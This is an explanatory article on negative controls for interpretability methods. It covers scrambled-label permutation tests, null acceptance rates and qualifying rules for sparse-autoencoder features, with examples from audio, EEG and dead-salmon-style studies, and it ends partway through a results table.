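# Negative controls for interpretability methods: scrambled labels, random windows and results of zero

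## What a feature-finding pipeline does and what a negative control is

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and much interpretability work tries to find out what those numbers represent. In one common kind of search, researchers record the activations on many inputs, split them into thousands of simpler components, and keep the components that respond to something a person would recognise, such as plural nouns in a text or laughter in a recording. Each of these components is a feature, which means a direction or unit in the activations whose strength researchers can measure on each input.

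A search through thousands of candidates can turn up a match by luck or because of some quirk in the data. A negative control checks for this by running the same search on data where no true match can exist, such as data with shuffled labels, and counting the features it still finds. The meaning of that count depends on how the search works.

### From activations to candidate features

The researcher first feeds text, images or sound through the network and stores the activations at one or more layers. This produces a lot of data. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) ran 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), which studied the speech models HuBERT and Whisper, worked with 50 activation vectors (lists of numbers) for every second of audio.

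A network's individual neurons are poor candidates for features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is a combination of neurons and the combinations overlap.

Many pipelines therefore get their candidates from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that trains on the recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of values f(x), nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list. Calling the rebuilt vector x̂, training makes the following sum as small as it can, here in the form that Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to images:

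‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the rebuilt vector gets further from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S adds up the sizes of the values in f(x) and the constant λ sets how much that total counts relative to the error. Some designs drop the penalty and instead enforce sparsity by keeping the largest values and setting the rest to zero. Aparin and colleagues did this, with an average of 50 active units per vector out of 6,144.

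Each of those 6,144 units is a candidate feature. The training uses no labels, and neither term of the sum involves human concepts, so the next step has to check whether a given unit matches something recognisable.

### Scoring the candidates

The pipeline now compares each candidate with labels that people have attached to the data. Aparin and colleagues took a label, such as laughter, and collected every unit that was active on samples with that label. They treated each unit as a detector that responds when its activation passes a threshold, and they tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 from the unit's lowest activation to its highest. They graded the detector by its F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its responses that fall on labelled samples) and recall (the share of labelled samples that get a response). F1 stays low unless both are high. If F1 rose above 0.5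 at any threshold, they counted the unit as a match.

That last sentence is an example of a qualifying rule, the fixed test that a candidate must pass for the pipeline to report it. A candidate that passes is a qualifying feature. One unit in HuBERT's fourth layer qualified for whispered speech with an F1 of 0.6. Because a unit can qualify at any threshold, it has many chances to pass.

Other groups use different rules. Stevens and colleagues started from the labels instead of the units. For each of 150 kinds of object in a set of photographs, they searched 16,384 units for the best detector. They counted the object as covered if that detector's average precision, which measures how well it ranks image patches labelled as that object above the others, was at least 0.3. Their best SAE covered 45% of the objects, compared with about 8% for principal component analysis, a much older way of splitting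 data into components.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched units in a language model to the tags that users put on forum posts. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, then discarded units that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They chose one cut-off after looking at the distribution of scores, and others by running the pipeline, inspecting the results and adjusting, but they held back one layer of the model and several forums from this tuning.

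Choices like these are part of the search, just as the SAE is. For the purpose of controls, a feature-finding pipeline is the whole procedure from activations to the list of accepted features, including every selection step and threshold. A control that reran only the final comparison would not test the earlier choices.

Some selection rules always return features. Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, scored the units of an SAE on an audio-language model by how much each unit's most representative clips resemble one another, then kept the top 5,000. Unlike a fixed threshold, which can return none, a cut by rank returns 5,000 features from any data, including noise, so it is a weak test.

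### Automated naming

The remaining features need labels, and there are usually far too many for people to label by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) set the pattern for using a language model instead. GPT-4 was given passages of text with a neuron's activations on them, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. More than 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or better, but the vast majority scored poorly.

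Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. Their explainer model receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each on which the feature is active, and writes a description of the feature. A scorer model then receives the description and a mix of new passages. In the detection test, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and it predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

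The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word stop" is too broad and wrongly predicts activity in many passages. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases after "won't".

For audio, the procedure has an extra captioning step. Aparin and colleagues joined the moments when a feature was active, cut the result into two-second segments and captioned each with an audio captioning model. A language model then merged the captions into one name. The name can be no better than the captions. A feature for the syllable "ba", for example, was named "a man is speaking".

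A naming model will write a description for every feature it gets, including those with no simple meaning. Paulo and colleagues expect the descriptions of such features to score poorly. The pipeline therefore relies on the score alone to tell good descriptions from bad ones, and there are two reasons to doubt that the score can do this.

A name may fit many features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had named and found that 82.1% shared their name with at least one other. The name "plural nouns" covered 101 of them. A high score for that name would show that it describes the feature's behaviour, but not which of the 101 features it refers to. McCann expects machine-written names to collide at least as often but did not test this.

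The other problem is that a scorer may not need the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. The code behind those tests puts the same number of marks on every passage where the feature is inactive, usually more than on the active passages (3.6 against 1.9 on average, for a small version of GPT-2). A rule that is given this number and answers "yes" whenever a passage has a different count reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the explanation, where guessing would give 0.5. The language models whose scores Neuronpedia stores reached 0.838 on the same tests.

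Chen concludes only that the height of a score is little evidence about the explanation, not that published rankings of features are wrong. In a further experiment, Chen cut passages at random points so that the scorer could no longer use the position of the strongest activation as a clue. The same scorer then predicted activations from either a feature's own explanation or a shuffled one. Over 49 features, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Chen needed this negative control to show that the scores in this experiment depended on the explanations.

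### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a run of the same pipeline on data from which the researcher has removed the relation it is meant to find. The idea comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers repeat a procedure without a key ingredient. If the solution still changes colour, something other than that ingredient is responsible.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. Epidemiologists usually cannot leave out an ingredient, so they look for a comparison in which the cause under study could not have had an effect. Suppose old people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who do not. If the vaccinated also break fewer bones, which a flu vaccine cannot prevent, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, and that may explain some of the difference in deaths.

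*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2010 definition's two conditions. The control must lack the causal link in question, and it must share the sources of bias that could produce a false link in the main study. Broken bones meet the second condition to the extent that frailty affects both fractures and deaths from flu.

The second condition is the harder one to meet in interpretability too. Digital silence, for example, is a weak test of whether a pipeline finds false features for birdsong. It contains no birds, but it also contains no wind or traffic, so a pipeline that finds birdsong features in wind would still pass. Shuffling the labels on the original recordings is better in this respect because it keeps the wind, the number of labels and every threshold the same. Shuffling also has weaknesses, which depend on how it is done.

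Bots and colleagues also describe a second approach, developed by Schuemie and colleagues, which uses many negative controls (37 in one application, 67 in another) to estimate how far results stray when there is no effect. The counterpart for a pipeline is the null distribution, the spread of its scores over many negative-control runs.

Faisal and colleagues included a control of roughly this kind in their audio study. They named features from randomly chosen clips instead of the most representative ones, and averaged over ten runs. Measured against the sound labels of a public dataset, these names had an F1 of 0.15, while names from the most representative clips had 0.60. The control provides a baseline for the 0.60, since names with no real connection to their features still scored 0.15.

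A positive control, by contrast, is a run on material where the researcher knows the sought relation is present. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter in a handbook for research on health records, treats both kinds of control as questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Where natural positive controls are scarce, epidemiologists can make them. For example, they can take an illness unrelated to a drug and double the number of cases among people who took the drug. The drug then appears to double the risk, and a sound method should report about that figure. The photographs that Stevens and colleagues used serve a similar purpose for SAEs, because people had already marked the objects in them. Positive controls measure what share of the features known to be present a pipeline reports, which is called its sensitivity.

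### Zero results and true nulls

A zero result is a run in which the pipeline finds no qualifying features, for whatever reason. It is a true null if there were no features that should have qualified. A well-made negative control contains no such features, so the pipeline should report zero. With real data, the researcher doesn't know whether such features exist, so a count of zero alone doesn't show whether the result is a true null.

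Aparin and colleagues' label search found no unit that reliably picked out animal sounds. They suggest that the two speech models encode the concept across many units, which would make the zero result a false negative. Their naming step, which doesn't use the labels, did find a feature for "birds chirping". The two findings are compatible, because a unit that responds only to birds would miss the dogs and frogs under a broad label, and low recall could keep its F1 below 0.5. Whether or not that happened here, a different rule might have given a different result on the same activations.

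Epidemiologists know a version of this problem. The methods article *Negative controls* warns that two biases can act in opposite directions and leave an estimate close to zero. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to write down in advance what they will count as a null result.

An example with invented figures illustrates these distinctions. A researcher has an audio model and 40 outdoor recordings. A listener has labelled 200 animal calls in the recordings, each as a two-second stretch, and the rest of the audio has no labels. An SAE trained on one layer of the model supplies 4,096 candidate features. A feature qualifies if it is strong during the labelled stretches and weak elsewhere, to a degree that the researcher fixed beforehand.

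Features that qualify may respond to the calls, or only to something that occurs alongside them. Animals call more at dawn, and if most of the 200 labels come from a few early-morning recordings, a feature that tracks the background hiss of those recordings could pass the same rule without responding to any calls.

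## Why a validation test must be able to return nothing

When a feature passes a qualifying rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how often a worthless candidate would also pass. If worthless candidates always pass, the researcher learns nothing from the test because its outcome was certain in advance.

### The evidence in a pass

Call a feature real if it has the relation the researcher is looking for, such as responding to animal calls and not to the hiss behind them. The evidence in a pass is then the likelihood ratio:

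P(pass | real feature) / P(pass | no real feature)

The vertical bar means "given". By Bayes' rule, once a feature passes the test, the odds that it is real are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose one candidate feature in ten is real, so the odds that a given candidate is real are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies these odds by the pass rate for real features divided by the pass rate for the others. If a lenient test passes 90% of both groups, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1. The test catches nine real features in ten, but a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 9 and so is no evidence that a feature is real. If a strict test passes 90% of real features but only 5% of the others, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. A pass then raises the odds to 18 to 9, a probability of two-thirds.

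Failing the strict test is also informative, because it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95 and lowers them to about 1 to 86. Failing the lenient test multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.1, which leaves them unchanged.

A test with a low pass rate can still be uninformative. If 5% of real features pass and 5% of spurious ones do too, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and passing is no evidence that a feature is real. Raising the threshold usually lowers both rates, but it makes a pass stronger evidence only if the rate for spurious features falls by a larger proportion.

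The same reasoning applies to a whole run. If the claim is "the pipeline found features in these recordings", the bottom number is the chance of at least one qualifying feature when no real one exists. That chance can be close to 1 even if each candidate faces a strict test. In the audio example, suppose a candidate qualifies if p is below 0.01, so one unrelated to the calls has a 1% chance of passing. If all 4,096 candidates are unrelated to the calls, about 41 will still pass. If they are also independent, the probability that none passes is 0.99 to the power 4,096, or less than one in 10^17. A researcher who reports only that some features qualified is therefore reporting a result that would almost certainly have happened even if none were real. Statistical corrections for this problem tighten the rule as the number of tests grows.

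### Designs that always return something

Sometimes a pipeline's design sets a high minimum number of results, and correcting for multiple tests won't lower it. The most common reason is ranking, as in the audio pipeline that always keeps 5,000 units. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a language-model agent to search for features, pick the top one by effect size and then explain it. Every dataset has a top feature, so the agent will always have one to explain.

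Ranking does no harm if a later step can reject the whole list. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of DNA that separate stretches that regain a chemical mark quickly from those that regain it slowly. They cut every model down to its ten most important features, a step that always returns ten features, whatever the data. They then checked whether each feature kept turning up in random subsamples, whether it was related to the outcome by itself, and whether the model got worse without it. The density of one pair of DNA letters passed all three checks. Models that could use only the letter at each fixed position gave no stable features.

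Picking examples by hand is also a kind of ranking. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) surveyed 3,575 genomics papers that used interpretability methods, using a language model to extract the details. Most reported one to three successful interpretations, and they typically did not disclose whether the researchers had looked at others. Zhou and colleagues then ran five such methods on five proteins that bind to known sites in DNA. For two of the proteins, the methods almost never pointed to the right site, yet examples that looked like successes were still easy to find.

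Pipelines that ask a language model to name every feature have a similar fault, unless the model can decline. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) asked five models to name the common function of a set of genes and state their confidence. GPT-4 confidently recovered the accepted name, or a more general one, for 73% of known sets, and it gave random sets zero confidence. Gemini-Pro and Mixtral-Instruct could also name known sets, but they were confident about random ones too. Newer models may do better, but a researcher would need to test them on random sets to find out. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* adds that such confidence scores come from the wording of the prompt, not from a formal test.

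A supplied name can also sway a human checker. In a study in *DECODE* (2026), one participant could find no concept in the examples that activated a certain feature. The participant then reread the examples with "careful examination of records" in mind, a name on which several automated explainers had converged, found several mismatches, and marked the explanation as needing revision. A less careful reader might have accepted the name.

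The problem is harder to spot when the threshold is relative. Suppose the rule accepts any candidate that scores more than three standard deviations above the batch average. If 10,000 scores follow a bell curve, about 13 or 14 will pass whether the scores are large or tiny, because the threshold shrinks along with the scores.

Rescaling a measure can even make noise score higher than a real effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a feature's average activation on two groups of inputs. Dividing the difference by the feature's standard deviation gave larger values under random labels than under the real ones, because noise from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction dominated the standard deviation. Without the division, the largest difference was 31.55 under the real labels. Over 200 random relabellings, it averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

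The last of these faults is selecting and testing on the same data. A feature chosen because it fits a dataset will fit that dataset. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, selected 129 SAE features related to whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar cites a classifier that used SAE features and reached 77.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, as a sign that the selection had found meaningful signal. But this is accuracy on the training data, where 50% is the wrong comparison. An ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,000 meaningless inputs and 4,000 training examples would get about 70% of those examples right. The 77.4% is therefore weak evidence for the selected features. They may still well be fine, because Enkhbayar's classifier had a penalty that limits such overfitting and the selection of the 129 features rests on a separate statistical method.

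*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) directly measures this fault. The researchers fitted maps between pairs of physical systems. In six control pairs, they deliberately broke the symmetry that the map was supposed to carry across. Five of the six controls passed a structural test on the data used for fitting, and two passed on new data. All six genuine pairs passed both times. These results give a likelihood ratio of 1.2 on the fitting data and 3 on the new data, though both figures are rough because there were so few pairs.

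The remedy is to split the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, describes one way to do this. In one part of the data, a text pattern must have a sufficiently strong and statistically significant association with a label, after a correction for the number of pairs tested. It must then meet both requirements again in a part that was not used to choose it. No pattern is guaranteed to pass both tests, so the procedure can return nothing.

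### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of a pipeline producing a positive result when there was no real effect comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner measured a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the researchers tested each voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods between them.

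The researchers used a threshold of p below 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About 8 would pass the threshold by chance before the cluster requirement was applied. The researchers had also smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels more alike, so voxels that pass by chance tend to form clumps that look like a region of activity.

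When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. The scan was effectively a negative control, and it showed that the corrected analysis could return nothing, even though the uncorrected one had returned a result. Bennett and colleagues took this as a reason for the vast majority of studies to correct for multiple comparisons, not as an argument against brain scanning. Many studies did not make the correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

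Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. In their simplest example, they fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. They tested components of its activations for a correlation with the reviewer's opinion, and several passed at an uncorrected p below 0.05.

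They call this the easy case, since a correction would remove it. Their proposal goes further. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, something inferred from a limited number of observations of the network, which therefore needs a margin of error and a stated alternative to beat. The researcher says what the explanation should predict, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to score the errors. The researcher then runs the same method on versions of the system that lack the mechanism in question. If there are B such null runs, the p-value is

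p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099. The added 1 keeps p above zero and the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of runs.

A validation test needs to specify what "nothing there" means, because the phrase can mean several things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes a variable with no statistical association with the outcome from one that adds no information beyond the other variables, and both from one with no causal effect. If two SAE units respond identically to birdsong, each is associated with the label, but neither adds information beyond the other. Both units would pass a test for association and fail a test for added information, and both results would be correct.

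Several different explanations can beat the same null, and Méloux and colleagues think this is the deeper difficulty. They give a toy network that copies its input, either 0 or 1, into units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off either unit, the other still reproduces the output perfectly. The explanations that the network uses only A, only B, or both all fit without error, so comparing them with chance can't separate them. The researcher has to intervene further. When the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B, and forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the one that uses only A.

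One reply is that these failures belong to particular methods, and that better methods will fix them. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on a method's flexibility, are statistical remedies that people have introduced case by case. That seems fair for chance findings. It is less clear how much their framework helps with rival explanations in a large network, where, as they acknowledge, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

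### An empty description that passes

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a failure that more data and a proper split cannot prevent, though they would have prevented several of the failures above. It comes from physics, where researchers often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables. A standard requirement is closure, which means that the future values of these variables must be predictable from the variables alone.

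A description that turns every state of the system into zero predicts its own future without error, because that future is always zero. It therefore has perfect closure, even though it contains no information about the system.

The researchers checked whether the empty description would pass a working test. They used a public collection of 137 chaotic systems, in which small differences in the starting state grow quickly, and 129 of them suited the test. The empty description passed on 124. It failed on the other five only because their published equations are undefined at the point the software used to represent zero, and a version that avoids that point passes on all 129. A more serious candidate, which kept the slowly changing directions of each system, passed on none. So on this benchmark, a pass was a fair sign that the description was empty.

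The researchers also required that a description let them reconstruct certain measurable quantities, chosen beforehand, clearly better than by guessing the average each time. The empty description failed this requirement on all 129 systems.

To measure how well such tests work, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate (NAR) is the share of candidates known to be empty or wrong that pass the test.
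- The positive acceptance rate (PAR) is the share of candidates known to be genuine that pass it.
- The consequence agreement rate (CAR) is the share of passing candidates, leaving out the known nulls, that also pass an independent test of something that should follow if the claim is true.

PAR and NAR estimate the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio. On systems that the researchers built with known answers, closure alone passed all 24 genuine descriptions and 47 of 72 empty ones, which gives a PAR of 1, a NAR of 0.65 and a ratio of about 1.5. When the researchers added the reconstruction requirement, all 24 genuine descriptions still passed and all 72 empty ones failed. When the software had to find the descriptions itself, 17 of 24 passed, so some of the losses in a full pipeline come from the search rather than the test.

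CAR separately measures whether the candidates that pass deserve the further claims people make about them. In the same paper's experiment on SAEs, all 16 nulls failed the test, but an intervention supported only 45% of the accepted features that the researchers could evaluate. CAR also depends on the sensitivity of the independent test, so it may be low because that test is not sensitive enough.

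NAR is only as informative as the nulls behind it. The researchers also tested claimed correspondences between the activations of two language models. The test accepted a correspondence if it could predict one model's activations from the other's, or if a common similarity score called CKA was high enough. None of the first three nulls passed, and this NAR of zero made the test look good. But the researchers judged those nulls too weak and replaced them with harder ones, and the test then accepted 12 of 20. One of the harder nulls rotated the claimed correspondence at random, which ruins it but leaves CKA unchanged, because CKA compares the two sets of activations and does not depend on the correspondence.

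### Does exploratory work need such a test?

A researcher looking through a new model's features for ideas may object that such tests are premature, since an idea can come from anywhere. Strict tests can also miss real effects. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that correcting for thousands of tests in brain imaging pushes real effects below the threshold, and that readers then treat these effects as if they were zero. Méloux and colleagues accept a version of the objection, since they exempt work meant to generate hypotheses.

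The objection holds for hypotheses. A researcher can, without running a control, list the 50 features that look most like birdsong detectors and give the list to someone who will test them. If most turn out to be worthless, only some effort is wasted.

"We found 50 birdsong features" implies that most of the 50 are real, but nobody can know that without some idea of how many features the same search would return if no real ones existed. Exploration makes this harder to judge because it usually involves more comparisons than anyone planned. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of an experiment with three factors, one with two levels and two with three. Counting the interactions, there are seven possible effects to test, so the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 30%.

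A paper can include both kinds of work if the researcher keeps them separate. In the SAE experiment above, the researchers took the 150 highest-ranked features from each of four model layers. All 600 were bound to clear the threshold, so the researchers did not report that as a result. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that brain images show all the effects but fade the ones below the threshold. Readers can then look for leads in the faded areas without mistaking them for findings.

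## Scrambling the labels

A researcher scrambles the labels by reassigning them at random among the examples, then runs the pipeline again. Any match the pipeline still finds is due to chance.

### The procedure

Statisticians call this a permutation test, and the idea goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1935. For a feature-finding pipeline it has six steps:

1. Fix the whole pipeline, including the qualifying rule and the one score that will sum up a run. The score could be the number of qualifying features, or the F1 of the best one.
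2. Run the pipeline with the real labels and store the score.
3. Permute the labels at random among the units, meaning the things that carry a label, such as animals or recordings.
4. Rerun every step that used the labels, and store the new score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m scrambled scores.
6. Count the scrambled scores that are at least as high as the real one, call that number b, and compute p = (1 + b) / (1 + m), the formula that Méloux and colleagues use for their null runs.

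Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. An SAE trained without labels can stay as it is, because scrambling would not change it. Feature selection and threshold tuning do use the labels, so they have to run again for each scramble. If the real run tried every threshold and kept the best, as in the audio study by Aparin and colleagues, each scrambled run must do the same.

Suppose a researcher picks the best of 4,096 candidates using the real labels, then scrambles the labels 1,000 times and rescores only that candidate. If the candidates are independent and none has any relation to the labels, the chosen candidate's real score will beat all 1,000 scrambled scores with probability 4,096/(4,096 + 1,000), or about 80%, because it was the highest of 4,096 scores and each scrambled score comes from a single candidate. If the researcher instead picks the best of all 4,096 candidates again after each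 scramble, the probability falls to 1/1,001.

A script cannot rerun some choices. Jørgensen and Hansen set several cut-offs by looking at results and adjusting, and nobody can repeat that honestly on 1,000 sets of scrambled labels. For such choices, data held back from the tuning is a better safeguard than scrambled labels, and they had such data.

### Why the formula adds one

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels have no relation to the data, the real score is one more draw from the same distribution as the m scrambled scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. Its chance of ranking first is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is the value the formula gives when b is zero.

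Many researchers have used b/m instead, which looks like the natural estimate. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, work out what this costs. When there is no real effect, b/m falls at or below a chosen level α with probability

(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 20 permutations and a level of 0.05, this comes to 2/21, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. At a level of 0.01 it is 1/21, nearly five times what the researcher intended.

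More permutations shrink the error, but it can still produce false positives when there are many tests. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a laboratory runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has an effect. About 30 genes will have a real statistic more extreme than all their permuted ones, and so get a p-value of exactly zero. The usual corrections multiply p by some number of tests, which leaves zero unchanged, so these 30 genes remain significant. With the added 1, their p-values are 1/1,001, which is not significant after correction for 30,000 tests.

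### One scrambled run is a spot check

With a single scrambled run, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. A bigger problem is that one run can't show how much scores vary between scrambled runs, so a researcher who gets a score near chance still doesn't know whether the next would be near chance too.

Even so, single runs are common, and researchers sometimes draw strong conclusions from this kind of check. For *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data*, Rashidi, Bain and colleagues (2026) trained a network on brain scans from 108 people to judge which of two people was better at a spatial task. With the real scores, the network's error on unseen people fell during training. With shuffled scores, that error grew, although the network still fitted the training data. They present these results as learning curves and conclude that the performance with real scores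 reflects "genuine neuroanatomical signal, rather than artifact, memorization, or spurious correlations".

The curves are good evidence against memorisation. They don't show how often a network would do well on shuffled scores by luck, because measuring that would take many runs. No number of runs could rule out an artefact. If people who did well on the task also moved less in the scanner, the network could have used the sharpness of the image, and shuffling the scores would have removed the relation between sharpness and scores too.

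### What scrambling preserves and destroys

Scrambling changes neither the activations nor the number of examples per label. A unit that is active almost everywhere stays that way, near-duplicate units remain near-duplicates, and a label with only 12 examples still has 12. Any of these can produce spurious matches, and they do so as often in the scrambled runs as they would in the real one.

Scrambling the labels destroys every relation between them and the data, including misleading ones. A real score far above the scrambled scores therefore shows that the labels and activations are related, but not why.

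In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five networks that other groups had trained on large collections of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Zare used the networks' activations to predict which of two datasets a recording came from, one of them from a hospital in Seoul. The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. All five networks scored 1.000 with the real dataset labels. With scrambled labels, each network's average over 20 scrambles was between 0.488 and 0.506.

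The permutation test result is as clear as it could be, but the two datasets differ in equipment, electrode layout, processing, population and diagnoses, so the result doesn't show which of these differences the classifier used. If a study took all its dementia patients from one hospital and all its healthy volunteers from another, a classifier could score perfectly by telling the hospitals apart, without any information about dementia, and it would beat the scrambled-label null just as easily.

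The test also assumes exchangeability, which means that if there is no real relation, swapping labels between units does not change the probability of the data. Phipson and Smyth state a slightly stronger condition, that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution when there is no effect. Both conditions fail if the examples come in families and the researcher scrambles the labels one by one.

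### Moving labels by animal, patient or recording

Suppose a study has 100 calls from each of four birds, two ill and two healthy. A feature is strong in every call from birds A and B and weak in every call from C and D, because A and B have harsher voices. Their harshness is unrelated to illness, but A and B happen to be the ill birds. There are six ways to pick two birds out of four, so the probability that the ill pair would be A and B was 1/6.

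If the researcher shuffles the 400 labels among individual calls, each bird ends up with about 50 "ill" calls and 50 "healthy" ones, so the difference between the groups nearly disappears in every shuffle. After 1,000 shuffles the p-value is 1/1,001, and the harsh voice looks like a near-certain sign of illness. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels by bird, so that all of a bird's calls change together, there are only six possible arrangements, including the real one. This gives the correct p-value of about 1/6.

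The 400 calls come from only four birds, so they provide only four independent observations of illness. More calls per bird would not help, because four birds can never give a p-value below 1/6. With eight birds, four of them ill, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, and p can be as low as 1/70.

When each source has only one label, as here, all the examples from a source must get the same scrambled label. If a source has examples of both labels, such as a patient recorded during and between seizures, the researcher can shuffle the labels within that source. This keeps the proportion of each label in each source the same, so a quirk of one patient affects the real and scrambled runs alike.

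In *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons*, Lee and Ko (2026) analysed 3,160 neurons from 19 mice that had received an injection causing itch or pain. A classifier separated the itch and pain neurons with an accuracy of 0.746, averaged over the two groups, but neurons from the same mouse could appear in both the training and test data. When they shuffled the labels within each mouse that had both labels, accuracy fell to 0.539. On mice left out of training, accuracy with the real labels was between 0.469 and 0.493, no better than guessing.

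So the classifier picked up a relation with the labels within individual mice, but that relation didn't carry over to new mice. Five of the 19 mice had only itch neurons, so the shuffle could not change their labels. This may be why the shuffled accuracy stayed above 0.5, since a classifier that can recognise a mouse can still guess that mouse's more common label. Lee and Ko describe this shuffle as a control, not a complete null distribution.

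For other measures, they shuffled the labels within each mouse 1,000 times and used the formula above. A model given six summary features of each neuron's signal did no better than chance on unseen mice (p = 0.732). In a separate analysis, neurons resembled others with the same label in the same mouse more than expected by chance (p = 0.001, which means no scrambled score reached the real one).

Differences between recordings, rather than between itch and pain, could explain even that last result. Each neuron took its label from its recording, so a mouse's itch neurons and pain neurons came from different recordings. A shift in the microscope's focus between the two could make neurons with the same label look alike. Shuffling the labels neuron by neuron doesn't rule this out, because it treats each neuron as a separate unit, while the injection, and so the label, applied to the whole recording.

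### Scrambled labels in the EEG study

Zare mainly asked whether the five EEG networks hold information about disease that standard methods lack. Zare kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on its activations. Where the data identified individuals, the classifier was tested on people it had not trained on. Zare ran label permutations for two of the networks, REVE and BIOT, on two datasets.

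One dataset has recordings from 23 children with epilepsy, cut into 2,428 four-second stretches during seizures and 7,284 from other parts of the same recordings. Every child has both seizure and non-seizure stretches, so Zare shuffled the labels within each child. The other dataset has recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy volunteers. Each person has one diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among people. For BIOT, Zare then gave each person's new diagnosis to all of that person's stretches. For REVE, Zare averaged the activations to get one vector per person.

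Each analysis used 100 permutations and refitted the classifier for each one. On the seizure data, Zare also refitted the steps that shrink and rescale the activations each time, separately for each held-out child.

| Comparison | Network | Labels moved | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, scrambled (mean ± SD) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | REVE | within each child | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
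| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | among people | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | REVE | among people | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal | BIOT | among people | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal | REVE | among people | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |
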